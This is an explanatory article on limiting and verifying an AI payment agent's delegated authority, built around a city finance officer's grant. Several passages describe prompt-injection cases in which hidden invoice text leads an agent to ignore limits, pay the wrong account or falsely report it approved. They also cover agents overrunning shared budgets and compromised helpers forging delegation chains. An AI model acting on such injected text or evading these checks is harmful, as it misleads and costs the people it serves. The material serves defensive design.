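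**One task or a standing grant.** *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for authorising specific tasks, so that permission for one workflow does not become a general licence to act inside an account. A separate grant for each payment would cap each loss at $5,000, but if the average invoice is $1,000, the officer might sign 40 grants a month. Surapani and colleagues warn that repeated requests cause fatigue and lead people to give blanket "remember my approval" permissions. Monthly grants would be a reasonable compromise for the city. They take two more signatures a quarter than one standing grant, but reduce the most the agent can spend on one signature from $120,000 to $40,000.

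An explicit prohibition is useful even if the system refuses everything the grant doesn't list, because someone may later add a permission or use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation or resource. "No changes to supplier records" still holds if a later administrator gives the agent write access to everything. The prohibition also shows an auditor that the officer considered the matter.

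### Six types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types, which a grant can combine. Temporal delegation, for instance, is a special case of conditional delegation.

| Type | What it allows | In the city's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the officer may do, without conditions | Not used |
| Scoped | A subset of the officer's actions or resources | Payments to approved suppliers, within both limits |
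| Conditional | Action only while stated facts hold | An employee has signed the delivery record |
| Depth-bounded | Passing authority on up to K times | K = 0, so the agent cannot pass it on |
| Temporal | Action within a stated period | 1 October to 31 December 2026 |
| Group | Action only if several people authorise the delegation | Not used; one officer signs |

Full delegation is equivalent to impersonation, as when the agent uses the officer's login. In group delegation, several people authorise the grant, for example two officers out of three. If the council's rule requires two signatures on every payment, two signatures on the grant may not satisfy it, and the city's lawyer should decide whether they do. Ibrahim and Li do not claim that their rule language can count approvals in general, so another trusted component would have to count them before the system records the delegation.

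### Translating the officer's words into rules

Someone has to write these choices in a form that software can enforce, and the city may be tempted to use a language model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this by asking a model to translate 372 access rules from ordinary English into Rego, a language for machine-enforced policies. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed all the tests. With a longer process that split each rule into parts such as subject, action, resource and condition, then checked and repaired the output, 50.3% passed.

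The single prompt mishandled 62.5% of prohibitions, often by writing a rule that ran without errors and prohibited nothing. It also dropped conditions. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe how "the assigned nurse" can become any nurse. The city's equivalent would be a rule that allows payment to any supplier, approved or not. The comparison somewhat favors the longer process, because the single prompt had no list of valid field names and no chance to correct its errors. Even so, the longer process failed on half the rules, which is far too many for an officer to sign its output without checking it.

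Translating the extracted rules back into English is a useful check. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a program writes each rule as an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original text states that rule. A person reviews the rules it flags. The finance officer could read sentences like these without learning Rego. But this check starts from the extracted rules, so it can easily miss one that the model never extracted. The officer should therefore also go through the original text line by line.

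*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes choosing a scope, which may depend on a model, from stopping later holders from widening it, which cryptography can do. Signing a scope does not correct it if it was wrong from the start.

### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

Once the limits are settled, the officer needs a record that nobody can change without detection. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a format for one. Ryan Nelson works at Authproof, which offers a hosted service built on the protocol.

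The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Its intended status is Informational, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. Nelson posted the first version on 26 April 2026 and version 10 on 13 June. Version 10 expires on 15 December, and he appears not to have posted a newer one by early December. In the April version, Nelson claimed that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". In version 10, he says only that it "reduces reliance on the operator", which is fairer because the operator still prepares the text for signature. Authproof describes its implementation as an alpha prototype.

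A receipt has nine required fields, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| receiptId | The identifier, computed from the rest of the grant |
| schemaVersion | The version of the format |
| scope | Lists of allowed and denied actions |
| boundaries | Prohibitions that the operator cannot override |
| timeWindow | Start and end |
| operatorInstructionsHash | A hash of the operator's instructions to the agent |
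| canonicalPayload | An encoded copy of the text to be signed |
| publicKey | The user's public key |
| signature | The user's signature |

Nelson bars ordinary language from the scope because a phrase like "manage email" does not specify which operations a program should permit. Optional fields tie the receipt to a particular model and set of tools.

Nelson's protocol has no required field that names the officer, the city or the agent. Other proposals record them. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, write a delegation as owner, agent, permission, start and end. For example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. The sample grant in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has a principal, a role, permissions, an expiry time and the policy version it came from. In Nelson's protocol, the city can put the names in an optional metadata field,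 which the signature covers. But software that does not recognise an entry there must ignore it, so naming the agent may have no effect.

The dollar limits have a similar problem. In the body of the draft, each allowed action has only an operation and a resource. An appendix adds an optional "constraints" object that could hold an amount, but none of the protocol's 15 checks uses it, and no field holds a running total. The city could sign and log both limits, but nothing would enforce them unless its payment system checked the constraints itself.

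### A receipt for the city

This shortened receipt leaves out the encoded copy and the long strings of characters. The names inside "constraints" and "metadata" are invented, because the protocol does not define any.

```
{
  "receiptId": "rec_...",
  "schemaVersion": "1.0",
  "scope": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "allowedActions": [
      {"operation": "read", "resource": "invoices"},
      {"operation": "read", "resource": "delivery-records"},
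      {"operation": "write", "resource": "payments",
       "constraints": {
         "currency": "USD",
         "maxPerInvoice": "5000.00",
         "maxPerMonth": "40000.00",
         "suppliers": "approved-list",
         "requires": "signed-delivery-record"}}
    ],
    "deniedActions": []
  },
  "boundaries": ["deny:write:supplier-records", "deny:delegate:*"],
  "timeWindow": {
    "notBefore": "2026-10-01T00:00:00-04:00",
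    "notAfter": "2027-01-01T00:00:00-05:00"
  },
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:...",
  "metadata": {"officer": "finance-officer", "agent": "payment-agent"},
  "publicKey": {...},
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The second boundary stops the agent from passing its authority on. The end time is midnight at the start of 1 January so that the grant includes all of 31 December. The offset from universal time changes from four hours to five because the clocks go back in November.

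Nelson requires at least one boundary and recommends a default set that includes "deny:write:\*", which the protocol defines as prohibiting every write to every resource. The other registered operations are read, execute, delete and delegate, so a payment has to be a write, and the city's agent could not pay anyone under the default. The draft's sample receipt has the same fault, because it allows an agent to write to a calendar and then prohibits all writes.

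The protocol suits short grants better than quarterly ones. By default, a session ends after 25 hours and needs fresh authorisation, and Nelson treats a receipt that appears in two sessions as a possible sign of misuse. An agent that pays bills every day might therefore need a new receipt almost daily. The format also has room for only one public key and one signature, so it does not support group delegation.

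### One fixed text and its identifier

Two programs can write the same JSON record with different spacing or a different order of fields. The meaning is the same, but the hashes differ. Nelson therefore requires every program to convert the record into one exact text, called its canonical form, before hashing it. The program sorts field names alphabetically at every level, removes spaces outside text values, keeps lists in their original order, writes numbers in their shortest form and encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard way of storing characters. The payment entry becomes a single line, split here to fit:

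```
{"constraints":{"currency":"USD","maxPerInvoice":"5000.00",
"maxPerMonth":"40000.00","requires":"signed-delivery-record",
"suppliers":"approved-list"},"operation":"write","resource":"payments"}
```

Nelson recommends the RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* as a compatible method, but the two methods treat accented letters differently. A computer can store the é in "Café" as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. Nelson's method converts both to the same form, while JCS leaves the text as it is. Two programs could then compute different identifiers for the same grant, and each would wrongly report that someone had altered it. The city can avoid the problem by referring to suppliers by number.

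Long numbers are also a risk, because JSON software commonly stores them with about 16 digits of precision. For example, the 17-digit account number 12345678901234567 comes back as 12345678901234568. The RFC Editor text recommends writing such numbers as text strings. Amounts of money are also safer as strings, provided that everyone writes "5000.00" rather than "5000".

If c is the canonical text of the grant, without the identifier, the encoded copy or the signature, then:

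receiptId = "rec_" ‖ hex(SHA-256(c))

Here hex means the hash written as 64 characters. The receiptId serves as the authority identifier. The program then adds this identifier to the grant, converts the result to canonical form again and signs that text.

The sample identifier in the draft has only 32 characters after "rec_", and the formal schema accepts as few as 16. At 16 characters, someone could find two grants with the same identifier in roughly four billion attempts, which a single graphics card can make in seconds. The identifier stored in the log would then match both grants, although the signature would still match only one. The city should require all 64 characters.

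### Signing and logging before the agent starts

1. The operator presents its instructions to the user, with the proposed scope, boundaries and time window.
2. The user reviews them.
3. The user signs the canonical text with a private key.
4. The user or the software submits the signed receipt to an append-only log.
5. The log adds a trusted timestamp and returns a proof that it contains the entry.
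6. The agent may start only after the software has confirmed that proof.

Because the log entry comes first, nobody can write a grant after a bad payment and backdate it. The log's timestamp, which comes from an independent time service, overrides the clock on the user's computer. If that service is unavailable, the agent must not act. A log entry must include the identifier but need not include the full grant, so the city must keep the receipt itself.

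### Changing $5,000 to $50,000

Now suppose that someone changes "5000.00" to "50000.00" in the city's receipt. The hash changes, so the identifier no longer matches the grant, and the officer's signature, which covers the old text, fails. A determined forger can go further:

| What the forger does | What exposes the forgery |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount | The identifier does not match, and the signature fails |
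| Also replaces the identifier | The signature fails, and the new identifier is not in the log |
| Also signs with another key and inserts its public key | The new identifier is not in the log |
| Also logs the forged receipt | The key does not belong to the finance officer |

The last line matters most, because the protocol checks the signature against the public key inside the receipt. None of the 15 checks establishes whose key it is, so the payment system must refuse any grant signed with a key that isn't in the city's record of officers' keys.

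The second of the draft's two descriptions of the signature check also has a flaw. A receipt holds the grant twice, in readable fields and in an encoded copy. In the first description, the software rebuilds the text from the readable fields, so the altered amount makes the check fail. In the second, it checks the signature against the encoded copy, but later steps read the scope from the readable fields. A receipt in which only the readable amount was changed would therefore pass. Comparing the two copies, or taking every value from the encoded one, would fix this.

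### The trial run

An officer may not know which operations the agent needs. Nelson says users often grant too much so that the agent won't get stuck, or grant too little and then widen the scope in frustration. His Scope Discovery Protocol addresses this by running the agent in a simulation before anyone signs.

Software intercepts the agent's attempts to use email, calendars, payments, files, databases and the network. It records each attempt and returns made-up data, so the agent can continue without real effects. From this record, it drafts a list of allowed actions, with a plain-language summary and warnings about risky operations, such as payments or anything the agent did more than 50 times. The reviewer adds or removes entries, and the user signs the result. The draft also denies payments by default, and denials override permissions, so the finance officer would have to remove that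 entry to let the agent make payments.

A trial can miss rare needs. If one invoice in 100 comes with a credit note that the agent must read, a trial of n invoices misses that need with probability 0.99ⁿ. The probability is about 60% for 50 invoices and falls to 5% at roughly 300. A September trial may also miss needs that arise only at the end of the year.

The trial can also collect too many permissions, because it records what the agent did, including anything unnecessary. If the agent opened the personnel folder while looking for an invoice, "read personnel files" goes into the draft scope. An unnecessary permission is a more serious error than a missing one, because it may go unnoticed until the agent misuses it, while a missing permission produces a refusal that somebody sees. The draft scope also has no dollar limits. In Nelson's sample output, 47 observed operations lead to two allowed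 actions and no amounts.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an agent should work within a policy and never write it. A trial run comes close to breaking that rule because the agent's behaviour supplies the first draft, so the reviewer must decide what the final policy allows. Nelson also offers a "guided mode" for operators who trust their agent, which observes, drafts, approves and finalises in one automatic step. The city should not use this mode for payments because it removes the reviewer.

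### How grants fail

The easiest way to keep an agent from getting stuck is to give it a wildcard. A receipt that allows "write" on "\*" can have a valid identifier, signature and log entry. If the agent then empties an account, an auditor may have to conclude that it acted within its grant. The officer should consider whether the city could bear the worst action the grant permits.

Another common shortcut is to put the limits only in the prompt, the written instructions to the model. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot enforce anything, so a separate component must be able to refuse the actions a model proposes. They treat training as a useful extra layer because it makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions. Ibrahim and Li likewise consider prompts alone unreliable against malicious text hidden in documents. If the $5,000 ceiling appears only in the operator's instructions,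 a line buried in an invoice might cause the agent to ignore it and pay $50,000. The hash in the receipt would show that the instructions still contained the ceiling, but it would not prevent the payment.

An operator may also sign for the user. For convenience, a vendor might hold the officer's private key and use it whenever the officer clicks "agree". The receipt then looks the same as one the officer signed, but the vendor could have produced it at any time. Nelson recommends keeping the key in dedicated hardware but does not require it. Even with hardware, a dishonest operator could show the officer a ceiling of $5,000 and send a grant with a ceiling of $50,000 for signature, because a typical security key has no screen. The city can guard against this by using its own computer to prepare the text for signing.

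An officer may also hold the key, see the correct text and sign it unread. Nobody can tell from the signature whether the officer understood the grant. *Accountable partial understanding* requires that whoever delegates can inspect what they are delegating, and treats a bare record that delegation occurred as insufficient. Few finance officers can inspect JSON, so the city should show what the grant does to real-looking requests. The results below assume that everything else about each request is in order:

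| Test request | Result under the grant |
|---|---|
| $4,200 to an approved supplier | Allowed, though the payments policy may still require approval |
| $5,200 to an approved supplier | Refused |
| $50 to a company not on the list | Refused |
| $3,000 when the agent has already paid $38,000 that month | Refused |
| A change to a supplier's bank details | Refused |
| $500 on 2 January 2027 | Refused |

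The city should run these requests through the payment system itself, because a table written by the operator only shows what the operator believes. If a result surprises the officer, the grant needs correcting before anyone signs it. The city can keep the results with the receipt as evidence of what the officer saw.

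## Passing authority on to other agents

The finance officer's first grant forbids the payment agent from passing its authority to other agents. Suppose invoices pile up, and the officer signs a new grant for January 2027 that lets the agent use two helper agents, one for building repairs and one for office supplies. The limits stay at $5,000 a payment and $40,000 for the month. The legal maxim against redelegation does not bind software, so the grant and the systems that enforce it have to limit the helpers.

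A careless hand-over can separate an action from the person who authorised it. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. They call this the transitive delegation problem.

A helper's authority must stay within that of the agent that created it. The grant must limit how many times authority can be passed on, and every chain of delegation must lead back to a person.

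### A test for each dimension

Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, splits a grant into seven dimensions and gives each its own test. Like Nelson's protocol, APS is an individual Internet-Draft and not a standard. The example values are invented:

| Dimension | The helper's grant passes if | Payment agent | Repairs helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The parent's permissions cover all of its own | Pay approved suppliers | Pay approved repair firms |
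| Spend | The currency is the same and neither limit is higher | $5,000 a payment, $40,000 in total | $5,000 a payment, $25,000 in total |
| Depth | It has at least one hand-over fewer left | 1 | 0 |
| Time | Its period lies within the parent's | 1 to 31 January | 4 to 29 January |
| Reputation | Its ceiling on the agent's trust score is no higher | 80 out of 100 | 80 out of 100 |
| Values | It keeps every required rule (it may add more) | Rules A and B | Rules A, B and C |
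| Reversibility | It allows nothing harder to undo | Compensable | Compensable |

"Compensable" actions sit between tentative and irreversible ones, and an action that nobody has classified counts as irreversible. If p is the parent's grant and c the child's, the whole rule is:

c ≤ p if and only if cᵢ ≤ᵢ pᵢ for every i from 1 to 7

Here ≤ᵢ means "no wider than" in dimension i. Every test must succeed, so a tight limit in one dimension cannot make up for a loose one in another. For example, a helper with a $100 limit and an end date in February fails. A grant that omits a dimension is invalid, not unlimited. The spending total does not reset each month, so a monthly limit needs a monthly grant like this one.

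As of July 2026, the released packages signed only scope, spend, depth and time, and handled the draft's other three dimensions as inputs to the policy check. This would matter little to the city, because the four signed dimensions are the ones an auditor can compare directly, while a trust score depends on who calculates it.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a task's purpose and to where data may go. In its example, an agent that may summarise a confidential contract creates a helper that may only format the summary for the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the helper starts.

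The comparison in Nelson's protocol is cruder. A helper's receipt, called a sub-receipt, must allow strictly fewer actions than its parent receipt, but this check, like the protocol's others, ignores amounts. The protocol would therefore reject a repairs helper that had the payment agent's three operations and a lower ceiling, but accept one that could no longer read delivery records and had its ceiling raised to $50,000.

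Designers also disagree about what should happen when an agent requests too much authority for a helper. *L3M* (2026) refuses the request rather than trimming it, and *AgentCap* (2026) treats it as malformed. *Bounded Agents* gives the helper the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope of its own role. The overlap can never exceed either scope, but the helper may start a job it lacks the permissions to finish. Refusal seems better for payments because it alerts somebody that an agent tried to widen its authority.

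### Where the chain starts and how long it may be

*SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a delegation chain as a sequence of tokens τ₀, τ₁, … τₙ that meets three conditions:

- the source of τ₀ is a human user;
- the recipient of each token is the source of the next;
- each token after the first contains the hash of the one before it.

Nelson likewise requires the user's signature on the first receipt, because an agent or operator that could create that receipt alone could authorise everything after it. The payment system must also recognise the key used for that signature, as it must for any grant. Pidlisnyi lets the verifier decide which first links to trust.

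*AESP* (2026), a proposal for agents that spend money, is stricter. A person signs the certificate and policy of every sub-agent, and a parent agent cannot approve its sub-agent's requests. This is worth doing for the city's two standing helpers, since it requires only two signatures. It would not suit an agent that creates dozens of helpers for a few minutes each.

Protocols differ in their depth limits and in how they count depth. AESP allows five levels. *AIP* (2026), short for Agent Identity Protocol, has a default limit of 3, which permits three hand-overs after the original grant. Nelson's default is also 3, but it permits only two hand-overs, because his protocol numbers the officer's receipt 0 and refuses any receipt numbered 3 or higher. To allow a single layer of helpers, the city would set the limit to 1 in AIP and 2 in Nelson's protocol.

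### Two helpers and one budget

The tests so far compare a helper only with its parent, not with the other helpers. Suppose the payment agent copies its own $40,000 limit into both helpers' grants. Each grant passes because its limit doesn't exceed the parent's, but together the helpers can spend $80,000. If the payment agent also keeps its own limit, the total is $120,000. If every agent created two more in the same way, the eight agents in the third layer of helpers could spend $320,000 by themselves.

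Preventing this takes a condition on the sum. If the parent has B left to spend and gives its helpers b₁, b₂ and so on, then:

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

The payment agent could give $25,000 to the repairs helper and $15,000 to the supplies helper, leaving nothing for itself. *Concordat* subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent agent's in this way. L3M treats the allowance as a loan. It does not lend more than the parent has left, and it returns the loan when the helper finishes.

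APS instead uses a single counter, so the total on a grant limits the combined spending of everything beneath it. Before a payment, the system checks the amount against the limit of every grant in the chain and reserves it against all of them or none. When the payment settles, the system moves the amount from reserved to spent.

Splitting the budget can leave money unused. Suppose the repairs helper has spent $22,000 of its $25,000 and the supplies helper $6,000 of its $15,000. The repairs helper can't pay a $4,200 bill, although the city has $12,000 left. With a single counter, the bill goes through and the month's total rises to $32,200. But a single counter requires every payment to reach the same ledger. Otherwise, Pidlisnyi says, nobody can determine the live total. A single counter suits the city better because all its payments go through one system. Splitting makes more sense for agents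 that spend through separate banks.

Telling the agents how much of the budget remains is a poor substitute for either method. *Global Coherence* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that shared a budget of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded the budget in all five trials, and teams that could see the live count exceeded it in four of five. When software enforced the budget at each command, every trial stopped at exactly 20. Five trials of one task is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because another agent can use the remaining runs after one agent checks the count and before it runs its next command. Simultaneous requests need their own safeguard.

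*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets and offers a library for the Rust programming language that prevents budgets from being copied. A program that tries to copy a budget does not compile, and splitting a budget uses up the original. The protection works only within the program, and any code allowed to create a new budget can get around it.

Crashes can also create duplicates. If the supplies helper crashes and the payment agent starts a replacement with another $15,000, a payment the first helper already sent may still go through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses this by transferring each share from the parent to the helper in one step, and by reserving money for payments whose outcome is unknown.

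### Three ways to carry the chain

The payment system has to learn from something that the repairs helper works for the payment agent, which works for the officer.

**Token exchange.** The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, has been a published standard since 2020. A program sends the token it holds to an authorization server, the system that issues access tokens, and receives a new one for the next step. For a payment by the repairs helper, the new token could contain:

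```
{
  "sub": "finance-officer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "repairs-helper",
    "act": {"sub": "payment-agent"}
  }
}
```

The "act" entry names the current actor, and any "act" entry nested inside it names an earlier one. Under the standard, services must base access decisions on the token's main entries and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The payment system may therefore refuse a request because of the repairs helper, the current actor, but not because of an agent earlier in the chain.

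Any service that trusts the authorization server can check a signed token offline if it has the server's public key, but exchanging tokens requires a connection. The service also has to trust the server's record of the delegation history. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that the "act" field records who acted but not the limits at each step, and that the server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated. They propose a new field for the missing information. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six ways to record and check the delegation path. Both are drafts from June 2026.

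**Tokens that the holder can narrow.** Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token to which its holder can add limits without asking the service that issued it. They call each limit a caveat. The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. If K is a key known only to the payment service:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $5,000 a payment")
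s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "repair firms only")

The payment agent holds the identifier, the $5,000 caveat and s₁. It adds the caveat about repair firms, computes s₂, and gives the helper the text and s₂ but not s₁. The helper can add a further caveat in the same way. It cannot remove the caveat about repair firms, because that would require s₁, which nobody can compute from s₂. Adding "at most $50,000 a payment" would not raise the $5,000 limit, because the service requires every caveat to hold. All tokens derived from the original keep its identifier, so the service can also run one spending counter for all of them.

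The holder can narrow a macaroon offline. The payment service can verify it without contacting anyone, unless a caveat requires fresh proof from a third party, such as an approval service. Anyone else, such as an auditor, would need K to verify it, and anyone with K can make new macaroons, so a macaroon is weak evidence in a dispute with the service. It also doesn't record who added each caveat. Because it is a bearer token, anyone who obtains a copy can use it within its caveats.

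Birgisson and colleagues outlined a public-key version that others could verify. AIP applies the same idea to AI agents. Each hand-over adds a block to the token, and verification fails if a block widens the scope, raises the budget or extends the expiry. Each block must also state the reason for the hand-over, which helps investigators, although the explanation may come from the agent itself. Surapani and colleagues class such token chains as early proposals that depend on adoption by the services agents call.

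**Linked signed receipts.** In Nelson's protocol, a sub-receipt contains its parent's identifier, and the agent that creates the sub-receipt signs the link. The verifier fetches the parent from the log, checks its signature, and compares the two receipts' time windows and actions. An auditor with the receipts and a reliable record of keys can repeat these checks years later without the operator's help.

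Under the draft, the verifier checks the agent's signature with the public key in the parent receipt. For the city's helpers, the parent is the officer's receipt, which contains the officer's key, so a genuine signature by the payment agent would fail the check. APS avoids this problem by naming the recipient of each grant and requiring the next link to come from that recipient.

The verifier also compares a sub-receipt only with its immediate parent. With two layers of helpers, a dishonest agent could log a middle receipt that exceeds the officer's grant, never use it, and act through a helper whose receipt fits inside it. The verifier would never compare the middle receipt with the officer's. AgentCap closes this gap by checking every link back to the root each time, without relying on earlier results. *Mandato* (2026) also treats the whole chain, rather than just its last link, as the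 unit of authority.

Anyone with copies of all the receipts can check signatures and limits offline. Those copies cannot show whether the officer has since withdrawn the grant or how much the helpers have spent. Nelson lets the officer mark a receipt so that an offline verifier must refuse it. In APS the result is "indeterminate", which a system must not treat as valid.

| | Who can verify the chain | Offline use | What it records about earlier links |
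|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Services that trust the authorization server, on its word | Checking a signed token, but not exchanging one | Names |
| Macaroons | Only the service that issued the token | Narrowing and basic checking | Limits, but not who set them |
| Linked receipts | Anyone with the receipts and trusted keys | Signatures and limits, but not withdrawals or totals | Keys and limits |

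The city could reasonably combine these, using tokens for each request because most services already accept them, and keeping linked receipts for the auditor.

### Between organisations

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) found that existing OAuth methods work well inside one organisation but may be inadequate across several. For example, if the repairs helper needs to collect invoices from a repair firm's billing system, the firm has no reason to accept a token from the city's authorization server.

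*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) relies on single sign-on, which the city and the repair firm may already have set up. Many business systems accept logins from a customer's identity provider, the service behind single sign-on. Under the draft, the city's application presents proof of the login to the city's identity provider and receives a grant meant for the repair firm. The firm's authorization server then accepts the grant and issues an access token for the firm's system. This approach, known as Cross-App Access, will not help with a small firm that has no single sign-on arrangement with the city.

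In May 2026, Parecki and colleagues' draft was a working-group document, which has more backing than an individual proposal but is not yet a standard. A more general method, described in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026), is further along. It uses a grant obtained in one organisation to get an access token in another. The IESG (2026), which approves IETF standards, invited final comments on the document until 11 May, and version 14 followed in June.

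An APS chain can start from the kind of grant Parecki and colleagues describe. The organisation importing the grant must first verify it and sign a record that identifies who is answerable for the check. Pidlisnyi does not allow the importer to invent a spending limit. If the original grant has no spending terms, the importer needs an explicit basis for a limit or it cannot build the chain.

### Splicing

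Splicing means joining valid links from different chains into a chain that nobody authorised. Suppose the parks director has also given the payment agent a grant for park maintenance, and the agent has used it to authorise a helper to pay contractors up to $1,000. Someone then presents the finance officer's grant followed by the link to the parks helper. Both signatures are genuine, the payment agent received the first link and issued the second, and $1,000 is within the $5,000 limit. If the verifier checks nothing else, the city pays a parks bill under the finance officer's authority.

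The hash condition in SentinelAgent's definition prevents this. The parks helper's link contains the hash of the director's grant, which does not match the officer's, and changing the hash would invalidate the signature. APS puts the parent's identifier inside the signed text for the same purpose. It also requires each action to use one chain, so an agent with two grants cannot combine their scopes or budgets.

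Token exchange is more exposed because a program can submit one token for the person and another for the actor, and the standard does not require the server to confirm that both come from the same task. A compromised helper could pair tokens from separate tasks and receive a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place. An optional "may_act" entry in a token can specify who may act for the person, which limits this attack but does not tie the two tokens to one task. Because services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, a false history does most damage to the audit trail.

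The *Delegation Receipt Standard*, a research project separate from Nelson's protocol, cites a 2025 Microsoft flaw, CVE-2025-55241, as an example of splicing, but *One Token to rule them all*, the account by the researcher who found it, describes a different problem. Microsoft's internal services acted for users by wrapping an "Actor token" in a second, unsigned token that named the user. An old programming interface for Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, failed to check which customer organisation the Actor token came from. The researcher obtained an Actor token in a test organisation, wrote another organisation's identifier into the unsigned token, and could then impersonate any user in that organisation, including its most powerful administrators.

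The flaw is a poor example of splicing because it did not combine links from two delegation chains. The confusion may have arisen because Microsoft used a name similar to "actor token", a term in the OAuth standard. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after the report in July 2025 and found no sign of abuse in its records. A chain of signed receipts would have helped only if the old interface had verified it, and that interface skipped a much simpler check.

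## Checking each action against the grant

A signed grant limits an agent only if the system checks each request against it before money moves. One component, the decision point, determines whether the rules allow the request, and another, the enforcement point, lets it through or stops it.

Older security designs usually put the enforcement point between a user and a resource, such as a database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves it to the tool call, when an agent asks another program to do something. The city can then stop a payment even if the agent was allowed to read the invoice for it.

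### One payment, step by step

On Wednesday 18 November, the city's agent has a $2,600 invoice from a roofing firm to pay. The finance officer approved Monday's $4,200 payment, so the agent has spent $30,500 of its $40,000 for November.

1. The agent proposes a payment, giving the invoice number, the firm, the amount and grant 17.
2. The enforcement point confirms which agent sent the proposal and rejects it if a field is missing.
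3. The decision point assembles the authority context from the city's records.
4. It compares the request with grant 17 and policy 8, and answers "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person".
5. On "allow", the enforcement point sends the instruction to the bank, using a credential that the agent never holds.
6. The system writes an action receipt, whatever the answer was.

The $2,600 payment is within the grant, leaves $6,900 for the month and stays below policy 8's $3,000 threshold, so it goes through.

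This sequence protects the city only if the agent has no other route to the bank. In *Mandato*, the enforcement point is a proxy that looks to the agent like the tool, and the real tools accept connections only from the proxy. The city would need to cancel every login that lets its agent reach the payment system directly, because a single forgotten API key would let the agent bypass all the other checks. Mandato's decision point uses no model output. Its rules are simple comparisons, such as whether an amount falls in a range or a name appears on a list, so the system can explain each result in a line. Mandato is still under construction and has an evaluation plan but no results.

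The two components should stay separate. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft, merging them exposes the judging component to malformed requests and leaves investigators unable to tell whether an action passed the decision step or bypassed it.

### Where each fact comes from

| Fact | Where the decision point gets it |
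|---|---|
| Grant and limits | The officer's signed receipt, checked against the log and the city's record of officers' keys |
| Officer still in post | The staff directory |
| Agent's identity | The key that the agent used to open the connection |
| Supplier and bank account | The approved supplier list |
| Amount owed | The invoice as the city received it |
| Work received | The delivery record that an employee signed |
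| Spending so far | The payment system's ledger |
| Approvals | The approval system |
| Policy version | The policy store, searched by date and time |
| Time | The server's clock |

The decision point treats the agent's proposal as a set of unverified claims and takes none of these facts from it. It uses the invoice number in the proposal only to find the invoice, then reads the amount from the invoice.

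*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for systems that check agents' actions, treats the model and the software around it as possibly compromised, because they process text from outsiders and nobody can inspect the model's reasoning well enough to know how that text affected it. If a hidden line in an invoice leads the agent to pay a different account, it can also lead the agent to report that the account is on the approved list. An agent that hasn't been compromised can also misremember the month's total.

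*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes that a trusted registry, rather than the agent, classify each action from the tool and the type of request. A manipulated agent could then still ask for an irreversible bank transfer, but it could not pass the transfer off as refundable. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, it assigns the matching class that uses the most of the irreversibility budget.

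It is harder to establish where an instruction came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes giving the decision point this information too, so that it can tell the principal's orders apart from text the agent happened to read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, similarly separates evidence from authority. An agent can use a trusted directory to identify a recipient the grant already allows, but adding another recipient because of text in a document would widen the grant. However, once a model has read both the officer's instructions and an invoice, its output does not reliably show which one prompted the request. The city can avoid much of this problem by always taking the bank account from the supplier list, even if the invoice lists a different one.

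### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in a 1988 paper. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

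The compiler had its own authority to write statistics and was also acting for a user who had no right to touch the billing file. Its request to open the file didn't specify which authority it was using, so the operating system allowed the request if either one covered the file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. The user had no right to the billing file and so would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

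The payment agent can be confused in the same way if it holds two grants. Suppose the parks director has also allowed it to pay park contractors up to $2,000 per payment. A mowing contractor, who is also on the finance officer's approved list, sends the parks department a bill for $2,700. If the agent's request is only "pay $2,700", a system that searches for any suitable grant will find grant 17 and pay, despite the parks director's limit. If the request names the parks grant, the decision point compares the bill with that grant alone and refuses the payment.

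A manipulated agent could name grant 17 instead. The software that opens the parks department's invoices should therefore attach the grant identifier, and the decision point should check the identifier against the department that ordered the work.

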